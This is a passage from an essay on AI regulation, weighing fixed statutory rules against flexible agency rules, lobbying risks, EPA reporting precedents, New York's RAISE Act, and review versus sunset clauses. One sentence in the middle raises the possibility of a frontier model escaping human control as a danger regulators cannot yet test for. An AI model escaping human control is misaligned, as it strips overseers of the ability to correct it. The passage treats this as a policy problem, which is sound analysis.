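A fixed rule is hard to misunderstand, and changing it takes a public vote. If an agency can move a threshold or accept a new kind of evidence, companies, which know more about their models than the regulator does, can lobby it quietly for years after the public has lost interest. An agency that can extend a reporting rule can also shrink it, as the EPA did in 2006 when it let more factories use a short form that left out the quantities they released.

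Fixed rules have this problem too. Companies also lobby legislatures, and New York's governor weakened the RAISE Act before it took effect. A fixed rule can also weaken without anyone changing it, as a computing threshold does when training methods improve. In 2009, Congress reversed the EPA's decision, partly because people who used the data could see what they had lost.

Some supporters of flexibility would judge companies only by results. In 2025, the energy writer Vernon described a plan from Jack Devanney, the founder of a nuclear startup, to base reactor licenses on tests and results instead of on whether a company followed a set process. That is sensible for a valve or a cockpit door, but nobody has a complete test for whether a frontier model will escape human control, so for now regulators also need to check how companies reach their conclusions. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*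 argues that process rules should come first anyway, because they help regulators learn what the stricter rules should be.

A well-designed review clause can limit the damage from lobbying. Under a sunset clause, a law expires unless the legislature renews it, so a company that opposes the law only has to delay renewal. If the law instead stays in force while it is reviewed every two years, delay doesn't help the company. The law could also require the agency to publish its evidence and let an independent board comment before relaxing a rule.

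Rules that are easier to tighten than to relax can outlast the case for them, as happened with the air marshals. That risk is reasonable to accept for rules on irreversible dangers, such as the release of a dangerous model's weights. An expiry date makes more sense for rules on chatbots or paperwork, where a mistake in either direction is easier to correct.
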